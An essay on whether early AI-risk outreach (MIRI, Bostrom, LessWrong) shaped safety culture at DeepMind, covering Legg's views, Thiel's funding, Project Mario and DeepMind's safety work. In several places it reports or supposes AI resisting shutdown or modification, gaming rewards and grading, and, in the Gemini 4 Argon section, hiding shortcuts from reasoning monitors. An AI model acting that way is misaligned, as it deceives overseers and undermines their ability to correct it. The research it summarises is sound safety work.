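# Did Early Outreach to Engineers Shape Safety Culture Inside Later AI Labs?

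## What the outreach was and how its influence can be tested

Between about 2000 and 2020, a small network of writers, institutes and conference organisers tried to persuade programmers, scientists and investors that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. "Outreach" here means those efforts. Some of the people they reached later founded, funded or worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These are AI labs, meaning companies or company divisions that train their own large, general-purpose AI models. Such labs commonly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Many also employ people to work on alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

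People who know this history disagree about what the contact did. The oldest of the institutes, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes on its About page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and MIRI (2024) held that without a government-led suspension of frontier research "an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely". *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 Transformer article on the politics of AI risk, offers a harsher reading in passing when it says the "doomer" canon inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. If that is right, the warnings helped to start one of the companies they were meant to restrain. Neither remark shows what happens inside a lab when an engineer thinks a model is unsafe to release.

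### The channels

The network began on mailing lists. In the 1990s the Extropians, technological optimists who hoped to outgrow human limits, argued about machine minds by email. In one surviving message, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, argues with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about whether a superintelligent machine would be moral (Yudkowsky, 1998). Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, in 2000. *Timeline of AI safety* gives 27 July of that year as the date he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI. The network used "singularity" to mean the point at which machine-driven progress outruns human understanding.

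The audience widened in the mid-2000s. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. From 2006 to 2012, the Singularity Institute held yearly Singularity Summits, which brought researchers and investors together. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were then starting DeepMind, reached the investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Summit. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, were also the main funders of the early institutes. The economist Robin Hanson opened the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's essays there became the starting point for LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. The rationalist community, a network of people concerned with clear reasoning and, increasingly, with AI risk, grew around the two sites. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI describes building such communities as its primary focus from roughly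 2006 to 2012.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the ideas to people who would never have joined a mailing list. Brundage (2015) notes in a review that the book follows its subtitle, covering first the paths by which machines might come to exceed humans in nearly every field, then the dangers, then strategies. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Burden et al. (2023), in a history of the field titled *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, think the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding, and a much stronger claim would be hard to support. A conference in Puerto Rico followed in 2015, and by then workshops and career advisers were steering young engineers towards AI safety work.

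Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy have studied this network in its mature form. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four activities that sustain it: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that the spread of members through industry, academia and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI". This is good evidence of the network's reach, but a study of forums and prizes cannot show that the network changed what labs did, such as by leading one to hold back a product.

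### The argument and its two halves

Nate Soares, then the institute's director, laid out the case in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). It runs as follows.

1. Humans have a general ability to solve problems across very different domains. It evolved in the few million years since our line split from the chimpanzees', so the list of insights an engineer would need to reproduce it may be fairly short.
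2. Machines could come to have far more of this ability than any human. Brains are physical systems, and nothing suggests that evolution stopped at the physical limit.
3. Systems that much more intelligent than people would decide what the future looks like, much as humans now decide what happens to other species.
4. Such systems will not be beneficial by default.

The fourth claim contains the warning, which is based on a model of how a goal-directed machine works. One part of the system predicts how the world would look after each available action, another part ranks those predicted worlds, and the system takes the action that leads to the highest-ranked one. If the ranking rewards only a world without cancer, the fastest way to get there may involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tries to change the program, because interference would delay the cure. The machine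 might fully understand that its makers would be horrified, but understanding what they want would not give it a motive to comply.

Bostrom gave the two ideas behind this their usual names. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine won't necessarily be kinder. Instrumental convergence, which builds on a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, holds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom's example was a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory.

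Each of the four claims has its doubters. Hanson has argued versions of the view that intelligence is a collection of special-purpose skills, with no general ability to reproduce. Soares himself thought the third claim was the most uncertain, since an AI might have to trade with humanity instead of overpowering it. Much of the dispute about the fourth claim is over the assumption that a superintelligence would strictly maximise some score. Burden et al. observe that humans, the most general intelligence known, do not obviously behave that way.

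The most important point for the history of the labs is that the first three claims contain no warning and amount to a case for building AGI. Soares ends his second claim by saying that machines designed to solve the world's largest problems could improve it at an unprecedented pace: "In other words, AI matters." An engineer who found the first three claims convincing and the fourth far-fetched would come away believing that AGI is possible and far more important than any other project. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books reached many more readers than the mailing lists did, held roughly that position and expected the singularity in 2045. The case for building AGI and the warning both appear in the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 article, which calls an ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it, a condition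 that is easy to leave out.

Even people who accept all four claims may not act cautiously. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls people trying to build AGI telling him that anyone who slows down to work on safety will lose to a project that does not care about it. He had once said such things himself. So the message could add to capabilities (what AI systems can do) both through listeners who ignored the danger and through those who took it seriously and decided to try to build AGI first.

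### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The Singularity Institute was itself the first organisation to act on the promise without the danger. Yudkowsky's reasoning at 17 or 18, as Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs it, took the form of an expected-value calculation. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, and that branch drops out of the sum. One may therefore act as though life has a meaning; humans have failed to discover what it is; so the right course is to build a mind that can. To the objection that such a mind might exterminate humanity he had an answer ready. Either extermination would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right, in which case nobody has grounds to object. (He later saw that the cancelling trick works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, which ought to have made him suspicious.)

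In December 1998, Bostrom pointed out to Yudkowsky that some very intelligent people are wicked. He argued that a superintelligence might also recognise what is good and still not care, so its makers should build in strong moral drives and take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that values written in by hand would contain errors, which would grow along with the machine's intelligence, and that it would be far better to program the machine to look for correct answers and trust what it found. He also thought delay could only make things worse, and compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop.

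When the institute opened twenty months later, its goal, as MIRI later described it, was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Moving away from that position took years. In September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of an earlier manifesto, "The Plan to Singularity", as obsolete. In June 2001 he published a design for a benevolent machine. Late in 2002 he concluded that his proposals from the 1990s would have been disastrous if anyone had been able to carry them out. MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around 2003, but Burden et al. say the exact moment is unclear.

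The dates matter because Yudkowsky's outreach changed as his views did. Programmers who came across him in 1999 found him urging everyone to hurry, but by 2008 he was telling AGI researchers to stop.

### What counts as safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. People used it loosely until the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). By that definition, an organisation has a safety culture when its characteristics and its members' attitudes ensure that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, "as an overriding priority". Applied to AI labs, the term means the shared habits, rules and expectations that determine whether people notice dangers, raise them and act on them,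 even when that requires sacrifices.

The nuclear experts expected every operator to respond to their description with "But this is what we do already", so they looked for visible signs of the attitude it described. A sound operator has a written policy that puts safety above production targets and project schedules when they conflict. It has internal units, independent of the production line, that monitor safety and report to senior management. It provides enough trained staff and money for people to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure". The counterparts in an AI lab are a safety team that reports directly to top management, a budget of staff and computing power that isn't cut in busy quarters, somebody with the power to delay a release, and a published safety framework that states which dangerous abilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

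A founder's stated beliefs should be considered separately from the lab's conduct. In 2023 the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so their signatures are not evidence of differences in how the labs behave.

Outward signs can mislead as well. The IAEA group warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The website *Nuclear Safety Culture* describes the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's test, which is to look for places where an organisation's behaviour contradicts its professed values and then find out what drives that behaviour. The standard case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers scattered across NASA and its contractors knew the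 rubber seals were a hazard, but NASA launched the shuttle anyway. The warning signs the paper draws from this and other disasters include constant rush, a dislike of bad news, and compliance for show. Its remedies include senior posts for safety staff and a tolerated place for what it calls curmudgeons.

Kroll and colleagues, quoting Ahmed's study, also complain that the outreach network has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and ignored what safety science knows about organisations. They even reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, which seems too strong, because a machine with bad goals and a company with bad habits can both be dangerous. But they have found a real gap. Soares's four claims concern the goals of a machine and don't cover reporting lines, deadlines or who may halt a launch. An engineer could believe all four and still work in a lab where nobody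 has the power to halt one. For outreach to have shaped safety culture, people inside the labs must also have turned a belief about machines into rules for their colleagues.

### Why founders might matter

Founders are in the best position to do that, and evidence from ordinary technology companies suggests that their early choices last. In 1994 James Baron and Michael Hannan, of Stanford's business school, began to follow young high-technology firms in Silicon Valley. *The Road Taken*, by Baron, Burton and Hannan, covers the first 100 firms, all in their first decade. The researchers interviewed founders about how they had originally meant to run their firms, and added surveys and archival research. The sample later grew to 167 firms in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* and 200 in Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy*.

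The team used the interviews to identify each founder's "blueprint" for employment, which covered what was supposed to tie employees to the firm, how the firm would coordinate and control their work, and what it would select them for. The answers clustered into five types. These include "star" firms, which hire and reward exceptional talent; "commitment" firms, which run like a close family; bureaucratic firms, which rely on formal procedure; and autocratic firms, which rely on close oversight by the boss.

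Rigoglioso (2007) reports in a summary for the business school that firms that later altered the founder's blueprint were three times more likely to fail than firms that kept it, and that their long-term stock valuations were nearly six times lower. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) found that replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider did not significantly raise the failure rate unless the blueprint also changed. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) partly explain the harm in *Labor Pains*, where they found that changing the blueprint increased staff turnover, which did further damage.

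The study concerns hiring and control, and it did not measure attention to danger. The researchers also did not assign the changes at random. Founders and chief executives told them that firms sometimes tightened controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short, so some of the changes that seem to have caused trouble may have resulted from it. In nearly half of the firms, the founders left culture to the employees, and only 6.6 per cent had the formal personnel management of a typical company, which suggests that many founders never turn their convictions into rules.

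The lesson for AI labs is limited but useful. Early arrangements are hard to undo and can outlast the person who made them. Someone looking for the influence of outreach should therefore spend less time on what a founder read as a young adult and more on what went into the lab's charter, reporting lines and first hundred job offers.

### Four links and three rival explanations

A claim that outreach changed a lab has to hold at four separate points.

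- **Contact.** The person met the arguments, and met them before making the choice in question.
- **Conviction.** The person came to believe them, including the part about danger.
- **Decision.** The person then did something because of that belief which they would not otherwise have done.
- **Practice.** The decision became a rule or habit that lasted, through changes of staff and through at least one occasion when it was expensive.

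Contact with outreach is easier to document than its effect on a lab's practice, because attendance lists and comment threads are records of contact, while practice happens in meetings that outsiders do not see. A test of influence also has to record whether a decision improved safety. Someone who founds a lab for fear that a worse one will build advanced AI first is acting on the outreach's arguments, so the decision may count as influence without making anyone safer.

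The influence of the outreach depends on what would have happened without it, which no one can observe. Researchers can only assess how well other explanations account for the same facts, and there are three serious ones.

People who were already worried may have sought out the outreach. This is plausible because people chose to attend the Singularity Summit, and for most of its history MIRI aimed its message at people who might do relevant technical work. Comparing dates is a way to check. If a founder voiced the worry before the first known contact, outreach did not create it, though it may still have supplied colleagues, money and a vocabulary.

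Others may have reached the idea without the outreach, since it was already publicly available. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published on the problem in 1960 and Good in 1965. The novelist Vernor Vinge raised the possibility of the "physical extinction of the human race" in 1993. In 2004 the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of AGI at some length, in an analysis that MIRI later thought independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Posner is the strongest example, because he wrote after MIRI was founded and apparently wasn't influenced by it. But none of these men built a community that kept repeating the warning to people of hiring age, and this may be what outreach added.

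A practice may also have come from regulation, customers or incidents, as safety practices usually do in other industries. The nuclear industry adopted the term "safety culture" after Chernobyl, and Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". A lab whose founders had never heard of Yudkowsky would presumably still test its models if the law required it or a bank refused to buy untested ones. Comparisons with labs whose founders had little contact with the arguments can help separate these pressures from the influence of outreach. Timing can help too, because a practice that a lab adopted before any law, large customer or public accident is hard to attribute to those pressures.

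### Ranking the evidence

Emails, forum posts, charters, tax filings and employment records from the time deserve the most weight because the people who wrote them did not yet know what would happen later. These documents may still leave out some of what the writers thought. Yudkowsky's 1998 message to Bostrom, for example, ends with his standing disclaimer that "I'm not telling you everything I think I know."

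Testimony under oath comes next. Witnesses can be punished for lying and face hostile questions, but they are usually speaking years after the events, with a stake in the result, and on matters that lawyers have chosen.

Memoirs and interviews rank third, because people remember their pasts as neater than they were. Yudkowsky says that memory is "reconstructed each time we recall", and he does not trust how he has pieced together his own. Institutions also simplify their histories. MIRI now recalls that it set out simply to accelerate AI, trusting that intelligence would bring morality. Yet the first mission statement in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, taken from a tax form, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two accounts could both be true if Friendliness then looked like the easy part, but the later one leaves out that Friendliness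 was a stated aim.

Credit from rivals is the weakest evidence of influence. A competitor who says that the doomsayers inspired the industry seldom witnessed the events firsthand, and often means the compliment as a criticism. The claim deserves more weight only when making it goes against the speaker's interests.

One small case for the test is the claim that Bostrom's 1998 objection turned the Singularity Institute away from its rush to build superintelligence. Contact is certain, since the exchange survives. Conviction followed, at least in part. By June 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treated it as an open question whether a new mind would be "benevolent or malevolent", and offered a design meant to make it benevolent. But the claim fails on the decision, because Yudkowsky still intended to build. He later wrote that his 2001 self did not say "Stop" even after noticing the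 problem, partly because admitting that one is not ready to write code lowers a person's standing among AGI researchers, and mostly because he did not feel in his gut that "Nature was allowed to kill me". When he did stop, late in 2002, he attributed it to a new insight of his own into optimisation and did not mention Bostrom.

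## DeepMind, whose co-founder first met the outreach in 2000

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Legg had come across the outreach in 2000 and wrote down his views at several points afterwards, so the evidence for the first two links, contact and conviction, is unusually good.

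### Legg's path from 2000 to 2011

Around 2000 Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics, was a software engineer at Webmind, Ben Goertzel's AI company in New York. Yudkowsky gave a talk there, which Legg credits with making him take superintelligence seriously. In a later comment on one of Yudkowsky's essays, Legg says he has only a "vague recollection" of the talk. He remembers getting the impression that Yudkowsky thought the singularity really could arrive within about ten years, but he doesn't mention any warning.

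That fits Yudkowsky's views in 2000, when he still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. The talk may well have given Legg the case for AGI without warning him of its dangers. Kurzweil may also deserve credit for Legg's interest in AGI. Legg told TIME for a 2023 profile that after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a young engineer, he first forecast a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university in 2003 for a doctorate at an AI institute near Lugano, Switzerland.

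By the time he finished, he was writing about the danger too. Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which learns to act optimally wherever a general-purpose agent can, provided it has unlimited computing power. Legg turned the theory around to get a measure of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

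Here π is the agent and μ ranges over every environment that a computer could simulate, each of which gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count most. An agent scores well by earning rewards across many environments. The formula doesn't measure whether those rewards are worth earning, which is close to Bostrom's point that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Legg could therefore have come to the worry about AI risk through his own research. He also suggested using the measure to guide artificial evolution towards more intelligent programs, which is capabilities research.

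Legg closes the thesis by asking whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He argues that if the effects would be profound, and there is even a small chance of seeing them in the foreseeable future, people should prepare now, because societies take centuries to settle moral questions while technology keeps advancing. He quotes Good's line about the last invention that man need ever make but omits the condition that follows, that the machine be docile, though he goes on to say that such machines might bring "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He calls the Singularity Institute "perhaps the premier organisation" working on the problem, but notes that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute's Canadian arm gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work. An October 2009 listing on the events site Upcoming (2009) advertises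 a talk in which he put the same question to the public.

Legg was blunter in his comments to Yudkowsky, written around the time of the thesis. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving friendly AI before building a powerful AGI, and he thought it would fail. He expected people who worked on friendliness without a concrete design to miss important things. He also expected somebody else to build the first powerful AGI before they finished, so their results would not matter. His own policy was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". Most AI researchers he spoke to about safety thought the idea was "nuts", and he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered the question. Yudkowsky had complained about AGI builders who said that careful developers would lose to careless ones. Legg accepted the danger but reached the same conclusion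 as those builders. Two years later, he co-founded DeepMind, which aimed to build AGI first.

LessWrong interviewed him in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old. He named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought it would be hard to make AI safe before anyone understood how it would work. He also feared that publicity could lead to an arms race if large companies or governments began "to secretly panic". His company was trying to build human-level AI and he had nothing obvious to gain from saying these things, so they show that he was convinced of the risk.

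### Thiel's investment

Legg met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Hassabis had designed computer games and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. He wanted to build AGI as much as Legg did, but neither had the money to do it. In August 2010 they went to San Francisco to speak at the Singularity Summit. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis, then 34, walking nervously to the podium, starting to say what he wanted to build, and stalling before the word "AGI".

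Thiel was a patron of the Singularity Institute and its conference. Yudkowsky introduced the two researchers to him at Thiel's house, and Thiel's investment firm put $2.25 million into DeepMind. The conference, the introduction and the investor all came from the outreach network, so whatever its effect on safety, the network helped fund an AGI company.

Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about one per cent of the company. He took no part in the first round, though accounts of the funding often put him beside Thiel, as if the two had launched the company together. Tallinn has called one such sentence "moderately misleading". He had a strong interest in safety, but a stake of that size carries little power over a company's decisions.

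Without Thiel, DeepMind would probably have found it very hard to raise the money in 2010. Legg observes in his thesis that academics generally avoided the subject of truly intelligent machines, and he told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, had thought him "pretty crazy" for his forecast. A cautious investor who asked a professor for advice would have heard much the same. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), attributes Thiel's readiness to invest partly to his liking for positions that most people rejected.

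The difficulty did not last long. By late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, but little more than a year later Google and Facebook both wanted to buy it. Eccentric AI projects could also get money from outside the network. Legg's thesis describes Numenta, which Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm Pilot, had founded to build AI modeled on the brain's cortex.

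A fair guess is that the Summit brought DeepMind forward by two or three years. Even a lead that short matters in a field with few experts. In his thesis, Legg thanks Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul and Alex Graves, who were part of his academic circle and all later worked at DeepMind. Thiel's money let DeepMind start hiring before the large technology companies were competing for the same people.

### Hassabis and the single project

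Legg's history does not represent the whole company. Mallaby writes that Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis had spoken at the group's conference, but he went to find an investor.

Hassabis's plan for safety was to gather an elite group of scientists at a secluded site, where they would work only on building a safe superintelligence. Mallaby traces this idea to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains on a space station to fight an alien species. Hassabis identified strongly with Ender. He also saw himself as a pure scientist in the tradition of Newton and Einstein, and the two ambitions sometimes conflicted.

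The plan overlapped with the outreach in one respect. Mallaby says that Hassabis shared the assumption that the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world in which a single body makes the decisions at the highest level. Hassabis may have picked up the idea from Legg, with whom he had been discussing AGI since 2009, or he may have reached it through the novel and the history of physics. The record doesn't show which. Either way, the plan would work only if there was just one serious project, so DeepMind had to stay far ahead of everyone else or persuade its rivals to join. This gave Hassabis a reason to move fast at the start, but the plan didn't cover what to do if a competitor appeared.

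Suleyman, whom TIME describes as a progressive activist, worried about a different range of risks, medium as well as large, including unemployment. According to Mallaby, he was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. So at least one advocate of outside oversight had concerns that owed little to Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. The founders obtained two unusual terms, a ban on Google putting their technology to military use and a board to oversee its ethics and safety. Hodson reports that the second promise was backed by a legal contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. His account relies on unnamed sources, and neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot judge how binding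 it was.

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google less for safety than because Google could credibly promise enough computing power and he was tired of raising funds. Facebook had offered more money, but he turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The founders did use their bargaining position to ask Google for safeguards that no ordinary start-up would have thought of. They also asked for computing power, and Google delivered only that.

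The oversight board met in 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, whom Hassabis had earlier alerted to the dangers of AI, attended, as did the investor Reid Hoffman. By the end of the year, both men were backing OpenAI, a direct competitor. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed that they had listened to DeepMind's plans at the meeting and used what they heard against him. The board never became a working body. Some of the people with the power to inspect the lab were free to set up a rival, a design flaw that safety specialists in other industries would have spotted.

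The military term lasted longer. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, which made DeepMind's condition part of company-wide policy. Google removed that passage in February 2025. Hassabis co-signed the blog post announcing the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The year before, about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, so some of the staff still supported the founders' condition while Hassabis was preparing to give it up.

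### Project Mario

With the board gone, DeepMind's leaders tried to get the same protection by separating, at least partly, from Google. They negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure, in secret talks under the name Project Mario. One model they considered was a type of company that nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single corporation should control a technology as powerful as AGI.

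Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, did not agree and refused to let the lab go. Mallaby documents considerable tension between him and Hassabis around 2017, and portrays Pichai as rather short-sighted about what AI might become. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, understood DeepMind's ambitions better, but they had stepped back from daily business and did little to counter him. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported this a month later. Oversight of DeepMind's work on ethics went to a council made up mostly of senior Google executives.

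Commercial motives could explain Pichai's refusal. Google had paid for the laboratory and covered its losses for years, and few chief executives would hand such an asset to a body they did not control. What matters for the four links is that the founders acted on a belief about AGI, spending years on the attempt even though it somewhat strained their relations with Google. They lacked the power to prevail because control had passed to Google with the shares in 2014.

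Much of this history comes from interviews that Mallaby and others conducted long afterwards with people who have reputations to protect. The failure of Project Mario is the best-supported part, because DeepMind announced it to hundreds of employees at the time. Any account of what the founders would have done with their independence is conjecture. OpenAI had the kind of independent structure they wanted, and its experience suggests that such structures also come under pressure when a lot of money is at stake.

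### Warnings to applicants

Legg had more room to act inside the company. The Wikipedia article *Shane Legg* cites a 2017 report that much of his job as chief scientist was supervising recruitment, deciding where DeepMind should focus its efforts, and leading its safety work. The person most convinced of the danger therefore had a say in who joined. Baron and Hannan's study of Silicon Valley firms suggests that this kind of early influence lasts.

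Legg used job interviews to tell applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong. Few companies warn applicants that their product could be catastrophic. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future. Her account matters because it comes from an applicant rather than from Legg.

Legg said he gave applicants these warnings to "see how they react to it", since many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and to learn how comfortable they were thinking about things beyond the state of the art. An applicant could pass by being excited, so the test selected for people who took AGI seriously, whether or not they were inclined to slow it down. Legg also started an internal AGI community, which he described as "just a bunch of people at DeepMind who are passionate about AGI". By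 2023 it had about 600 members, a quarter of the staff. This shared belief may make it easier to raise concerns about superintelligence informally, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to delay a launch.

### The technical safety team

The team Legg built is the clearest product of his convictions. By 2016 DeepMind employed researchers to study how advanced AI systems might go wrong. Jan Leike had taken his doctorate under Hutter and worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Victoria Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. Laurent Orseau, another theorist of universal AI, whom Legg thanks in his thesis, also joined. Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students, joined later, and Hutter arrived in 2019. About half of these researchers came through the outreach network and half through a small school of mathematicians,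 and several belonged to both.

Their early papers turned the network's arguments into experiments. In 2016 Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, about a problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards. If a robot earns rewards for sorting boxes and an operator sometimes has to switch it off, the robot loses reward with each interruption and may learn to avoid the operator. Orseau and Armstrong worked out conditions under which interruptions don't affect what the agent learns. They showed that one standard learning method, Q-learning, already meets these conditions because it estimates the value of the best available action, regardless of what the agent was made to do. Another method, Sarsa, needs a modification because it learns from the actions the agent takes, including interruptions. The paper studies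 a version of Omohundro's problem, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, which is narrow enough to prove theorems about.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* followed in 2017, with Leike, Krakovna, Orseau, Everitt and Legg among its authors. It introduced eight small grid worlds, each posing one safety problem. In several of them, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures what the researchers want. In one, the agent can reach its goal sooner by pushing a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Two leading learning systems collected the visible rewards but did badly on the hidden score. This was a small result, since any system that sees only the reward will pursue it. But it gave engineers who had no patience with philosophy code they could run to reproduce a problem that had been argued about in terms of future machines.

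In 2016, no law required a company to study whether its software would resist being switched off, no customer was asking for it, and no accident had occurred, so these rival explanations account for little here. Google Brain is a rough comparison, because it had the same owner and faced the same laws. Some of its researchers wrote about AI safety, and it did good work on the reliability of image classifiers, but unlike DeepMind, it had no standing team on the risks of AGI. Legg is the most likely reason for the difference.

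The team's effect on the products is less certain. When DeepMind was preparing Gemini, its answer to ChatGPT, Legg told TIME that its methods for making the model behave were nothing special and were variants of what other developers used. He thought more interesting techniques might become necessary a generation or two later. He also gave himself and others a 70 per cent chance of solving the central problem by 2028, and said the solution might look obvious in hindsight. He was more hopeful than when he spoke to LessWrong in 2011. He attributes the change to research since then, on topics such as getting AI systems to understand human values, which he thinks many pessimists have ignored.

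### The Frontier Safety Framework

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, DeepMind could no longer set its own pace. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby some months later. In April 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. DeepMind had mostly published papers and worked on games, but its researchers now had to supply AI for a company with billions of users.

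In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm unless the company takes precautions. One such level might be the ability to give an amateur serious help in making a biological weapon. Researchers test models at intervals, with enough margin to get a warning before a model reaches a level. If a model comes close, the company is supposed to tighten security to prevent its theft and limit how people can use it. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version in September 2025. It added harmful manipulation to the list of risks, along with the subject Orseau and Armstrong had studied, models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The company updated the framework again in April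 2026.

Outreach deserves less credit for the framework than for the team. Anthropic and OpenAI had published comparable policies in 2023, and the British government had asked the leading companies for theirs before its AI summit that November. DeepMind published its framework only days before a second summit, in Seoul, where companies promised governments that they would have one. The actions of competitors and governments can explain the timing. Legg's team and its allies probably account for much of the content, and for DeepMind having people who could write it.

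In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that describes a system's abilities, limits and test results. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had publicly promised governments this kind of disclosure, most recently in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model before release, and it published a short card some weeks later. If that reply is true, Google tested the model despite the rush to release it but did not disclose the results on time, which is what one would expect of a company where safety researchers have secure jobs but little say over launch dates.

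Reporting has since become more detailed. In November 2025 Google published a framework report devoted to Gemini 3 Pro, in which it acknowledged that its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are "highly uncertain" because data are lacking. The following month Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to include access to its models and joint research on monitoring the written reasoning that models produce as they work. These steps give outsiders information about the systems but no veto.

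Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) goes further. It covers outside testing, monitoring after launch and restricted access for trusted users. A section on "AI control" covers monitoring and preventing unwanted behaviour by the model itself, and another covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. These are long-standing concerns of the outreach network.

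The most telling item is a mistake that Dragan and Popa (2026) admit in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so the penalty had taught it not to mention them. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa also report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though on rare occasions in training it tried to game its grading. Publishing a mistake that other developers can learn from is what the nuclear industry means by a safety culture. Doing so carries some risk because rivals and regulators also read these posts, though Google still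 chose which mistakes to publish.

### How far the four links hold

Legg certainly heard the talk. He told Yudkowsky that he remembered it, years before anyone had a reason to embellish the story. It is nearly as certain that the talk helped convince him, although Kurzweil and Hutter share the credit. The evidence that he feared AGI as well as expecting it dates only from around 2008.

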